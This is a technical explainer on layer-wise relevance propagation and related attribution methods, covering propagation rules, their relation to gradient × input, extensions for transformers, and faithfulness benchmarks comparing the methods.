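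The relevances add up to 5 in both layers, a property called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to electric current, which divides at a junction without loss. But conservation alone does not make scores meaningful. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear model whose output they divide in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The scores add up to the output, but they all have the same sign as it, so an input that lowered a positive output appears to have raised it.

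The 0-rule avoids this by keeping the signs. When Bach and colleagues explained a digit classifier's score for "6" on an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit had positive relevance and the upper arc, which a 6 does not have, had negative relevance. Their method also never differentiates the activation function, so they could apply it to an older kind of image classifier that contained a discontinuous step.

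### The 0-rule and gradient × input

The scores (6, −1) are the same as those of gradient × input, and the two methods agree in every ReLU network without biases. To see why, suppose that each neuron in some layer has a relevance equal to its activation times its gradient, hⱼ·∂f/∂hⱼ. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f and the gradient is 1. If a ReLU neuron is on, its activation hⱼ equals its sum zⱼ, and the two cancel in the 0-rule:

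Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · hⱼ·∂f/∂hⱼ = xᵢ·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·∂f/∂hⱼ = xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ.

The sums include only active neurons, because an inactive neuron has no relevance to pass down, just as it blocks the gradient. The equality therefore holds one layer further down, and repeating the argument extends it to the input.

Relevance propagation still equals gradient × input in a network with biases if each bias keeps its own share of the relevance. A neuron then passes on only the fraction 1 − bⱼ/zⱼ of its relevance. In the earlier example, the bias of h₂ keeps the −1 that gradient × input left out. Bach and colleagues also allow the bias's share to go to the inputs, which makes the scores sum to the output again but differ from gradient × input.

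In a ReLU network, LRP with the 0-rule gives the same scores as gradient × input, so a study that tests one has also tested the other. Any advantage of LRP must come from a different rule or from how it treats other non-linearities. For example, tanh(x) levels off at 1, and at x = 3 its value is 0.995 but its derivative is 0.01. Gradient × input therefore gives x a score of 0.03, while LRP passes the neuron's whole relevance back through the tanh and gives x a score of 0.995.

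But LRP does not correct every kind of saturation. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs zero and so receives no relevance. All the relevance goes to the constant 1, and x gets a score of zero, as it does with the gradient.

### Rules that reduce the noise

The 0-rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. At (1, 0.99), x₁ and x₂ contribute 1 and −0.99 to h₁. These sum to 0.01, so the shares are 10,000% and −9,900%. The relevance of h₁ is only 0.02, but it adds 2 to the score of x₁ and −1.98 to that of x₂. Three other rules limit such shares.

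The **ε-rule** adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢ·wᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

Adding ε to the denominator reduces the relevance that neurons pass back when their sums are close to zero, but some relevance disappears at every layer. A very large ε would absorb almost all of the relevance.

The **γ-rule** increases the positive weights. With wᵢⱼ⁺ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and with inputs that are not negative, the rule is

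Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢ·(wᵢⱼ + γ·wᵢⱼ⁺) / Σᵢ xᵢ·(wᵢⱼ + γ·wᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ.

For an active neuron without a bias, no input's share can exceed (1 + γ)/γ. This limit is 200% for γ = 1 and 500% for γ = 0.25. Setting γ to zero gives the 0-rule.

The **αβ-rule** distributes relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. It multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, where α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, it ignores negative contributions, and the γ-rule approaches the same behavior as γ grows. The original paper used the opposite sign for β and required α + β = 1, so the sign of β for the same rule can differ between papers.

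Here are the scores at three inputs, with ε = 0.1 in both layers. The last row shows the drop in f when each input alone is set to zero.

| Rule | (2, 1) | (1, 1.01) | (1, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule (gradient × input) | (6, −1) | (1, 1.01) | (3, −0.99) |
| ε = 0.1 | (5.46, −0.83) | (0.91, 0.92) | (1.08, 0.73) |
| γ = 1 | (4.67, 0.33) | (1, 1.01) | (1.04, 0.97) |
| α = 1, β = 0 | (4, 1) | (1, 1.01) | (1.02, 0.99) |
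| Ablation | (4, −1) | (1, −0.99) | (1.02, −0.99) |

The 0-rule scores jump between the last two inputs, and the other three rules remove most of the jump. However, the ε-rule's scores leave about a tenth of the output unaccounted for.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the scores for x₁ match ablation at all three inputs. x₁ alone activates h₁, so it should receive all of h₁'s relevance. But the scores for x₂ have the wrong sign at all three inputs. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output by 0.99 or 1 because x₂ was lowering h₁, and the rule leaves out that negative contribution. The score for x₂ barely changes between the last two inputs even though it is wrong at both, which shows that a stable score can be unfaithful.

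At (1, 1.01), every rule gives x₂ the wrong sign. The neuron h₁ is off there, so it has no relevance to divide among its inputs, even though removing x₂ would switch it on. None of these rules can detect an input whose main effect is to keep a neuron off.

Keeping some negative relevance does not solve this, and the αβ-rule can then pass on too much relevance. If a neuron has only positive contributions, the β part has no negative contributions over which to distribute relevance, so the neuron passes on α times its relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, applying the rule literally to the example at (2, 1) gives (16, 0), although the output is 5. Montavon and colleagues still recommend this setting when heat maps are too diffuse or when negative relevance is needed. They report that it worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

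### Different networks for the same function

LRP scores can also depend on how a network computes its function. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the stability of LRP with a network that computes max(x₁, x₂) for positive inputs as

½·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½·ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Gradient × input gives the larger input all the credit, so its scores switch abruptly at x₁ = x₂. With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP changes smoothly and gives each input half the credit when they are equal. This seems better than one-at-a-time ablation, which gives equal inputs zero credit.

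But x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the same maximum. At (1.2, 1), the LRP scores are (0.7, 0.5) for the first network and (0.2, 1) for this one, so the ranking of the inputs reverses. Gradient × input gives (1.2, 0) for both networks. LRP therefore violates one of the axioms behind integrated gradients (IG), that two networks computing the same function must have the same scores.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the scores are for. Someone studying how a network reaches its answer may want scores that reflect its internal steps, but there is less reason to accept them if the goal is to learn how the answer depends on the input.

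### The Taylor-expansion argument

The main theoretical argument for LRP uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and slope at another point. If f is zero at a point x̃, called a root, then

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃),

and each term could serve as the score of one input. Bach and colleagues considered doing this for the whole network but found it hard to choose the root. A root close to an image may look the same as the image, which makes the differences xᵢ − x̃ᵢ uninformative. A straight line towards an image of another class can pass through unnatural images.

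Montavon and colleagues instead describe deep Taylor decomposition, which expands each neuron separately. This makes the roots easy to find, but there are still many to choose from. The neuron h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has the value 1 at (2, 1), and three possible roots give three different divisions:

| Root | Scores for (x₁, x₂) | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 0-rule |
| (1, 1), which changes only x₁ | (1, 0) | α = 1, β = 0 |
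| (1.5, 1.5), the nearest root | (0.5, 0.5) | Shares in proportion to squared weights |

Each of the three divisions adds up to 1, so the Taylor expansion does not determine which rule is right. Montavon and colleagues choose the root according to the kind of input, using the second rule for ReLU activations, which cannot be negative, and the third for inputs that can take any real value.

The argument also assumes that a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a positive constant. Montavon and colleagues say this is approximately true because the constant depends on the neuron's activation only indirectly, through large sums. But the assumption can fail badly in a small network. With α = 1 and β = 0, if x₁ and x₂ were hidden neurons, raising x₂ from 1 to 2 while x₁ stayed at 2 would halve the ratio of x₁'s relevance to its activation, from 2 to 1. The approximation may be better in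 wide layers, but the argument doesn't bound the error.

The Taylor argument does not cover every trained network, because its derivation requires ReLU neurons with zero or negative biases. Montavon and colleagues suggest enforcing this during training, which doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model. The argument is a reasonable way to design propagation rules, but their scores still have to be tested for faithfulness by changing the input or the network.

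### Normalisation, gates and Euler's theorem

Transformers need additional rules because they contain operations for which gradient × input does not conserve the output. Euler's theorem explains many of these failures. If multiplying all the inputs by a positive number k multiplies the output by kᵈ, the function has degree d, and

Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ = d·f(x).

This explains three totals from earlier sections. The scores add up to the output for a ReLU network without biases (degree 1), to zero for a normalisation layer (degree 0), and to twice the output for a product of two inputs (degree 2).

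Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated how much relevance survives LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. They found that the fraction is

1 − Var / (Var + ε),

where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 gets through.

They solve this by treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass, which makes the operation linear, with degree 1. Programmers can do this with a stop-gradient, an instruction that leaves a number unchanged in the forward pass but makes its derivative zero. Running ordinary gradient × input on the modified network then gives the LRP scores, so programmers don't need to implement each rule separately.

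Freezing the divisor can hide a real effect. RMSNorm, a common normalisation layer, divides the activations by their root mean square. If it receives (3, 4), its first output is 3/√12.5, or about 0.85. For that output, gradient × input gives the two inputs scores of 0.54 and −0.54, while the frozen version gives 0.85 and 0. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 0.85, which matches the frozen score. But setting the second to zero raises the output by 0.57, which is close to the gradient × input estimate and far from the frozen score of 0. In a language model, one activation among thousands usually has little influence on the divisor, so freezing it should do less harm there.

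Many recent language models also contain gates, which multiply two values that both depend on the input. The half-rule halves the scores to correct the doubled total. For f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), it gives (3, 3) instead of (6, 6). Arora and colleagues point out that without this correction, attribution doubles each time a path passes through a gated layer. A path through ten gates would count 1,024 times too much compared with one that bypasses them through skip connections, so the error can change the ranking of units as well as the total.

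Freezing one of the two factors would also restore conservation, but it would give that factor no credit. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) compared the half-rule with freezing the gate on Mamba models, which process a sequence step by step and adjust their own parameters to the input. The half-rule scored 1.978 on a faithfulness test using film reviews, against 1.577 for freezing the gate, and 4.715 against 3.592 on images. They didn't test freezing the other factor because it carries the model's long-range information.

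### Smooth activation functions

SiLU and GELU, the smooth functions that many language models use instead of ReLU, do not have a fixed degree of homogeneity. GELU multiplies its input by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. At x = −0.75, its output is −0.17, but its gradient is only about 0.001 because the function is near its minimum. Gradient × input therefore gives earlier units almost no credit for their influence through this neuron.

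The identity rule passes the neuron's whole relevance back to its input. A stop-gradient implements this by treating Φ(x) as a constant in x·Φ(x). The coefficient at x = −0.75 is then Φ(−0.75) = 0.23, and multiplying it by the input gives the full −0.17. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derived the same treatment for SiLU by calculating how much its ordinary gradient breaks conservation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that Ali and colleagues had omitted this step, leaving the ordinary gradient in place for activation functions.

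The identity rule uses the slope of the line from zero to the neuron's current value, so it exactly predicts the effect of setting the neuron's input to zero. Its prediction can be much less accurate for other reference values. If x changes from −0.75 to −1.5, GELU's output rises by 0.07, from −0.17 to −0.10. Multiplying the identity coefficient by the change in x predicts a fall of 0.17, while the ordinary gradient predicts almost no change, which is closer. The identity rule is therefore easier to justify for ablation to zero than for comparisons with another input.

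### Attention

An attention head computes a weighted average of values from different positions in the text. Both the values and the weights depend on the input, so relevance can propagate back through both. Ali and colleagues treat the weights as constants, which makes the head linear and sends all its relevance through the values.

Freezing the weights avoids a problem with duplicated information. In the earlier three-position example, removing either of the two positions with the value 1 barely changed the output of 0.997. With frozen weights, each of these positions gets a relevance of 0.498, which better reflects their joint importance.

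But freezing the attention weights hides why the head attends to one position and not another. Suppose a model must complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The second "John" may matter because it directs a later head's attention away from John and towards Mary, but with frozen weights it gets no relevance for doing so.

Ali and colleagues tested their rules on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. Starting from an empty input, they restored words or other parts in order of relevance and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. These are the average scores over the nine datasets, where higher is better:

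| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.728 |
| Frozen attention weights | 0.737 |
| Frozen LayerNorm divisor | 0.777 |
| Both | 0.783 |

Most of the improvement came from LayerNorm. Freezing attention alone made the scores slightly worse on two datasets, so these results are only weak evidence for that rule.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, argue that ignoring the route through the weights does not solve the problem of explaining attention. They let relevance flow through the softmax. If Rᵢ is the relevance of attention weight sᵢ, the attention score aᵢ receives

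aᵢ·(Rᵢ − sᵢ·Σⱼ Rⱼ).

This is the gradient × input rule for softmax, so it does not correct for saturation. Where attention weights multiply values, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two, as the half-rule does.

In the three-position example, each 1 now receives 0.249 through the values, half as much as before. The weights receive the other half of the head's relevance, 0.498 in total, but the softmax passes only about 0.008 of this to the attention scores, and the rest goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues defend the bias term by noting that softmax gives each of N positions a weight of 1/N even when all the scores are zero, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. Ali and colleagues prefer a strict division with no bias term. The Taylor argument is compatible with both approaches.

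AttnLRP's softmax rule also depends on an arbitrary offset in the attention scores. Adding the same number to every score does not change the attention weights or anything else the head computes, but it changes the relevances the rule assigns. For example, consider two scores where only the first weight has relevance, equal to 1. If the scores are 2 and 0, the rule assigns them relevances of 0.24 and 0. If the scores are 3 and 1, it assigns 0.36 and −0.12. The total is the same in both cases, but the individual relevances differ, and they are then passed to different words.

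*Revisiting LRP* reports that existing LRP methods ignore positional encoding, the information a transformer receives about the order of its input. According to the paper, this omission breaks conservation and loses relevance that belongs to a word's position rather than to the word itself.

### The cost of choosing rules

Users of LRP have to choose a rule for each kind of layer, and a rule that helps in one model may not help in another. Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule in the linear layers of image transformers but not in language models, where they saw no visible noise. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found no discernible improvement from the rule in language models. For those models, LRP is therefore usually close to gradient × input with special treatment for normalisation, activation functions, gates and sometimes attention. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines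 these treatments to estimate the effects of activation patching.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of rule. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried the γ-rule in every combination of three kinds of layer in an image model. These are three of the eight results, where higher is better:

| Layers with the γ-rule | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 4.684 |
| Convolutional layers only | 4.715 |
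| All three kinds | 4.196 |

The best combination barely improved on using no γ-rule at all, and using it everywhere made the result clearly worse.

Montavon and colleagues recommend choosing LRP rules with a test that removes the highest-scoring features and measures how quickly the output falls. This is sensible if the aim is to do well on that test, but it gives tuned LRP an advantage over an untuned gradient if a later comparison uses the same test. A fair comparison should tune both methods, for example by choosing the noise level for SmoothGrad, and evaluate them on examples not used for tuning.

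New architectures also require new code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, note that the software for AttnLRP supports few model families and needs a modified copy of each model. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication instead of whole layers. Deep-learning libraries already record these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 models, including language, image and audio models.

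The graph stores only the values needed to compute the gradient, which can be too few for LRP. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the library does not keep a or b, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance of c between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues through the graph until it finds values from which it can reconstruct a and b. It then completes the postponed steps without going through the graph again. On the image classifier VGG, it scored 1.77 on a test of faithfulness, compared with 1.69 for a specialised implementation, and the two were equivalent on an image transformer.

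The choice of rule matters just as much when propagation is automated. To illustrate addition, Lee and Millan Arias divide relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. If a = 3 and b = −2, the sum is 1, and a and b receive shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The 0-rule would give shares of 3 and −2. The absolute-value rule prevents extreme shares, but it gives b a positive score even though b lowers the sum, which is the fault Bach and colleagues had illustrated with their linear model. Since every skip connection in a transformer is an addition, using this rule there could hide negative contributions throughout the network.

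## Testing which method finds the input features that matter

Most tests of attribution methods alter an input's features in order of their scores and measure how fast the network's output falls. Others use inputs whose important features the researcher already knows. LRP usually beats plain gradients, but its developers ran many of these tests, and the methods' ranking changes with the network and the test.

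### The perturbation test

In 2015 Samek and colleagues proposed a general procedure for images. It divides an image into regions, sorts them from the highest score to the lowest, and destroys them one at a time in that order. After each step, the network runs again on the damaged image, and the tester records the output for the class it originally predicted. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. The summary measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

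AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)).

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. The final value is the average over all test images.

The two-unit network f = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) outputs 5 at (2, 1). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output to 1, and then setting x₂ to zero lowers it to 0. The drops from the original output, including the initial drop of 0, are 0, 4 and 5, so the AOPC, which is their average, is 9/3 = 3. In the opposite order, the output rises to 6 and then falls to 0. The drops are 0, −1 and 5, so the AOPC is 4/3.

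AOPC depends only on the order of the scores. At (2, 1), the 0-rule gives (6, −1) and the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives (4, 1). Both rank x₁ first, so both get an AOPC of 3, even though the αβ-rule gives x₂ the wrong sign. A method can therefore do well on this test while being wrong about the size or direction of a feature's effect.

### The first large comparison

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ILSVRC2012, which contains ImageNet photographs of objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which contain scenes. At each step, they replaced a 9 × 9 block of pixels with random values. After 100 steps, they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process 10 times to reduce the effect of chance, so testing one ranking on one dataset took about five million forward passes.

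LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second, and sensitivity, the size of the gradient at each pixel, came last. On SUN397, sensitivity did worse than destroying regions in random order.

They gave several reasons for this result. Sensitivity measures which small changes would alter the class score, but the test measures something else. LRP separates evidence for a class from evidence against it and normalises the scores in each layer, while deconvolution does neither. They attributed the SUN397 result to the classifier having been trained on MIT Places, which did little to constrain its gradients in the part of the input space where SUN397 images lie. On MIT Places images, the same classifier's sensitivity maps did better than random order, at least in the first steps.

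They also argued that gradients are too local because the backward pass multiplies the signal at each ReLU by a factor that jumps between 0 and 1, while LRP does not. This argument fails for LRP's 0-rule, whose scores jump in the same places as those of gradient × input.

As a second measure, they compared the file sizes of the heat maps, reasoning that a good map should highlight the relevant regions and little else. Saved as JPEG images, the maps averaged 22–25 KB for sensitivity, 18–20 KB for deconvolution and 13–14 KB for LRP. The LRP maps were therefore less noisy, but file size can't show whether a map is right, since a uniformly grey map would be smaller still.

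LRP's developers ran this comparison. They pointed out that the test does not depend on conservation, the principle behind LRP. They also said the setup slightly disfavoured their method, because LRP treats an output of zero as the point of greatest uncertainty, whereas these classifiers had only learned to give the correct class the highest score. The developers used LRP settings from earlier work without tuning them.

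The choice of methods to compare with LRP is a more serious limitation. The sensitivity scores had no sign, so a region that lowered the class score could rank near the top, and destroying it would raise the class score. LRP ranks such regions last. Samek and colleagues did not test gradient × input, which also keeps the sign, although one of their LRP settings, the ε-rule with ε = 0.01, should be close to it in these networks. The experiment therefore shows that LRP ranks regions better than the size of the gradient does, but not how much of the advantage comes from LRP's propagation rules and how much from using the input's value.

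AOPC also depends on the network. When Samek and colleagues measured it at different stages of training on CIFAR-10, it tended to rise with the network's accuracy. So a higher AOPC in one paper than in another is weak evidence of a better attribution method, unless both papers use the same network.

In 2017 Samek and colleagues extended the comparison to a newer image classifier, GoogleNet, and to text. On 5,040 ImageNet photographs, the class score again fell much faster with LRP than with sensitivity. The text classifier sorted 20Newsgroups messages by topic. Deleting the highest-scoring words from 4,154 documents reduced its accuracy more when LRP chose the words than when sensitivity did. In a message correctly classified as medical, LRP also gave negative scores to "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which suggested the space topic. Sensitivity could not distinguish evidence for a topic from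 evidence against it. The researchers also tested a classifier of human actions in video, but they showed only LRP maps, so that example doesn't show whether LRP beats gradients on video.

### Tests with known answers

A tester can also build a task where only certain parts of the input matter, instead of damaging the input. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) does this with computer-generated pictures of 3 to 10 simple objects and questions about them. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", a good map should highlight the sphere. The background is the same plain surface in every picture, so the network can't use it to guess the answer, as it might use grass to guess that a picture shows a cow. The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions.

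Arras and colleagues score each map in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls on the correct object. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. Suppose five pixels score 6, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the object covers the first two. Mass accuracy is 7/10. The two highest-scoring pixels are the first and third, and only the first is on the object, so rank accuracy is 1/2.

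Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients (IG), Grad-CAM and LRP. Achtibat and colleagues, some of whom developed LRP, cite the results as evidence that methods like LRP give more reliable scores than the gradient. Arras and colleagues tried several versions of many of the methods, including five noise levels for SmoothGrad, and ten ways of combining the colour channels. They then reported each method's best result on each measure. This keeps the gradient methods from scoring badly because of poor settings, but it means the figures describe the best case. In ordinary use, the features that matter aren't known in advance, so users can't check which settings are best.

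It can also be unclear which objects a known answer should include. For a question such as "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", the network has to use the cube, but it also has to check where the other objects are. Arras and colleagues therefore made several answer keys for each complex question, ranging from only the uniquely named objects to every object in the scene.

In *Evaluating Neural Network Explanation Methods using Hybrid Documents and Morphosyntactic Agreement* (2018), Poerner, Roth and Schütze tested methods on text by joining pieces of documents on different topics into hybrid documents. If the network classifies a hybrid document as "medicine", the word a method scores highest should come from a medical document. In this test and a second one based on grammar, they found that LRP, DeepLIFT and their own sampling method were the most effective. This is evidence for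 LRP from outside the group that developed it. The hybrid-document test can mark a method down unfairly, because a word from another document can be real evidence for the predicted topic.

### Comparisons by other groups

Ancona and colleagues used a test that takes the size of the scores into account. They removed random sets of features and correlated the total score of each set with the resulting change in the output. But they tested LRP only with the ε-rule, which amounts to gradient × input in ReLU networks, so their comparison can't be used to judge the γ-rule or the αβ-rule.

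More recent image benchmarks often leave out LRP. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared methods that search for important regions with several others, including plain gradients and a variant of IG. They divided each image into about 64 regions. For their main measure, insertion, they started with a blank image, restored regions in order of score and calculated the area under the output curve, where higher values are better. For deletion, they removed regions from the full image instead, and lower values are better.

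The search methods did much better on insertion than the gradient methods. The basic one, greedy search, repeatedly tries every remaining region and adds the one that raises the output most, which takes about 4,000 forward passes per image. Its success shows that gradient rankings are far from the best available as measured by the insertion test. But greedy search optimises almost exactly what that test measures, so a different test would be needed to show that greedy search explains the network better in general.

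Insertion and deletion scores can also disagree. On the image classifier ResNet-101, Gu and colleagues' best method raised greedy search's insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened its deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. The regions that are enough to produce an output are not always the ones the network needs. In the earlier example f = max(x₁, x₂), either input is enough, so neither is necessary.

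### Results for transformers

In several tests, gradient × input worked much less well on transformers than on earlier networks. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) compared attribution methods on transformers and on older models with attention. It measured the area under the model's performance curve as high-scoring features are removed, where lower is better. On the older models, gradient × input scored 0.386, against 0.570 for a random ranking. On transformers it scored 0.560, against 0.581 for random. The sign of the gradient × input score also disagreed with the feature's actual effect in 12% of cases on the older models and 50% on transformers. These averages cover different datasets and models, so the attention layers may not be the only cause.

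Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP, which sends relevance through the attention weights as well as the values, against a wide range of methods. They removed features from the highest score down, then from the lowest score up, and measured the area between the two curves. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. For question answering, they measured how often the top-scoring word-piece lay in the correct answer within the text. These are the main results, where higher is better:

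| Method | Photographs (vision transformer) | Film reviews (LLaMa 2) | Wikipedia (LLaMa 2) | Answers found (Mixtral) | Answers found (Flan-T5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 | 47% | 5% |
| IG | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
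| LRP with frozen attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

AttnLRP came first or tied for first in every column. Gradient × input was barely better than random on LLaMa 2, and SmoothGrad was much worse than random on Wikipedia, even though Achtibat and colleagues had searched for good settings. Averaging over noisy inputs, as SmoothGrad does, therefore doesn't always help in large language models.

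The closest competitor to AttnLRP is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information moves between positions. The version in the table also weights them by their gradients. It tied with AttnLRP on Flan-T5 and beat LRP with frozen attention weights in every column except film reviews, but it only scores inputs, so it can't identify important neurons. On Mixtral, even gradient × input and IG found more answers than LRP with frozen attention weights.

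The attention rule accounts for little of AttnLRP's success on photographs. When Achtibat and colleagues applied the γ-rule with frozen attention weights, the score rose from 2.53 to 6.06. Propagating relevance through the attention weights as well added only 0.13. The γ-rule had barely helped in the image model of *MambaLRP*, so its value depends heavily on the architecture. Achtibat and colleagues also say that adjusting γ is crucial for accurate scores in vision transformers, so it is important to know how γ was chosen for any reported LRP result.

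*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) addresses a similar question by masking genes in the input of models trained on data from individual cells. AttnLRP scored 1.28, 0.95 and 5.14 for faithfulness, while attention rollout scored 0.02, 0.00 and 0.89. The study used the same kind of test to choose the best combination of LRP rules for each model, and AttnLRP's rules were not the best for every model.

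Subject-verb agreement provides a test with a known answer for language models. To complete "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to choose "are" over "is" because of "keys". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tested attribution methods on about 29,000 natural sentences by using them to explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verbs. Several of LRP's developers co-wrote the paper. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, where a sentence scores 1 if the subject ranks first, 1/2 if second, and so on. ALTI-Logit, a method from another group, divides the logit among the outputs of the layers and then traces the attention part back to the input.

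| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.407 |
| Gradient (size only) | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| LRP with frozen attention weights | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.808 | 0.623 |

A different method performs best on each model. On BERT-base, the plain gradient slightly beats AttnLRP, but on Llama it is close to random. The study found no explanation for why the results differ so much between models with similar components. Size seems unlikely to be the main reason, since BERT-base and GPT-2 small are about equally large, and the larger versions of all three models gave broadly similar patterns. Someone choosing a method for a new model therefore can't rely on how well it did on another.

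The gradient's success on BERT-base is also a reason to doubt that multiplying by the input always helps. In a task where changing the subject from singular to plural reverses the answer, the gradient, which measures sensitivity, may match the answer key better than gradient times input, which estimates the effect of setting the subject's embedding to zero.

The answer keys need checking too. According to the same study, an earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those answers and 0.81 with the corrected ones, a difference larger than the gap between most of the methods in the table.

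### Removing one word at a time

Removing features one after another mixes their separate effects with their interactions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead compares attribution scores with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing each word alone. The researchers trained BERT to classify short film-review sentences (SST) and full-length reviews (IMDB) as positive or negative. They also measured the difference in effect between removing the lowest-scoring words first and removing the highest-scoring words first.

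| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| LRP with frozen attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On the short sentences, freezing the attention weights more than doubled the correlation. You et al. then froze the weights in one layer at a time and saw the largest gains in the middle and later layers, with peaks at layers 6 and 10 of 12 for SST. They conclude that AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is a major source of error. The rule relies on the local slope of the softmax, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a word completely.

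The last two columns complicate this conclusion. On full-length reviews, both versions of LRP had about twice the removal gap of the leave-one-out scores. A likely reason is that some words in a review are redundant. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", each may get a low leave-one-out score even though removing both would change the prediction. A method that gives credit to both words can therefore correlate poorly with leave-one-out and still find the words that matter together. The low correlations are evidence that LRP and leave-one-out measure different things, but they don't show that LRP's rankings are poor.

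The correlations for signed methods such as IG are also questionable because You et al. divided each map by its total so that its scores summed to one. A negative total reverses every sign, which could turn a positive correlation into a negative one. They also did not test plain gradients, so their results cannot show whether LRP approximates leave-one-out better than a gradient does.

You et al. also showed, without relying on a benchmark, that AttnLRP's scores depend on how a network groups its multiplications. The product x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4) is 24 under any grouping. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication, so computing (x₁·x₂)·x₃ gives scores of (6, 6, 12), while x₁·(x₂·x₃) gives (12, 6, 6). Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input, because setting any one of them to zero removes the whole output. You et al. also built two small attention networks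 without softmax that computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, and neither set correlated noticeably with leave-one-out.

### Damaged inputs and the training data

If a network was trained without images containing blocks of random pixels, its output may change because of the blocks themselves as well as the loss of what they cover. This can distort a perturbation test, as the earlier function 10·x₁ − 9·x₂ shows. Its two pixels are always equal in real data, and at (1, 1) its output is 1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 10, to −9, so the test favors a method that gives x₁ a huge score, although such an input never occurs in use.

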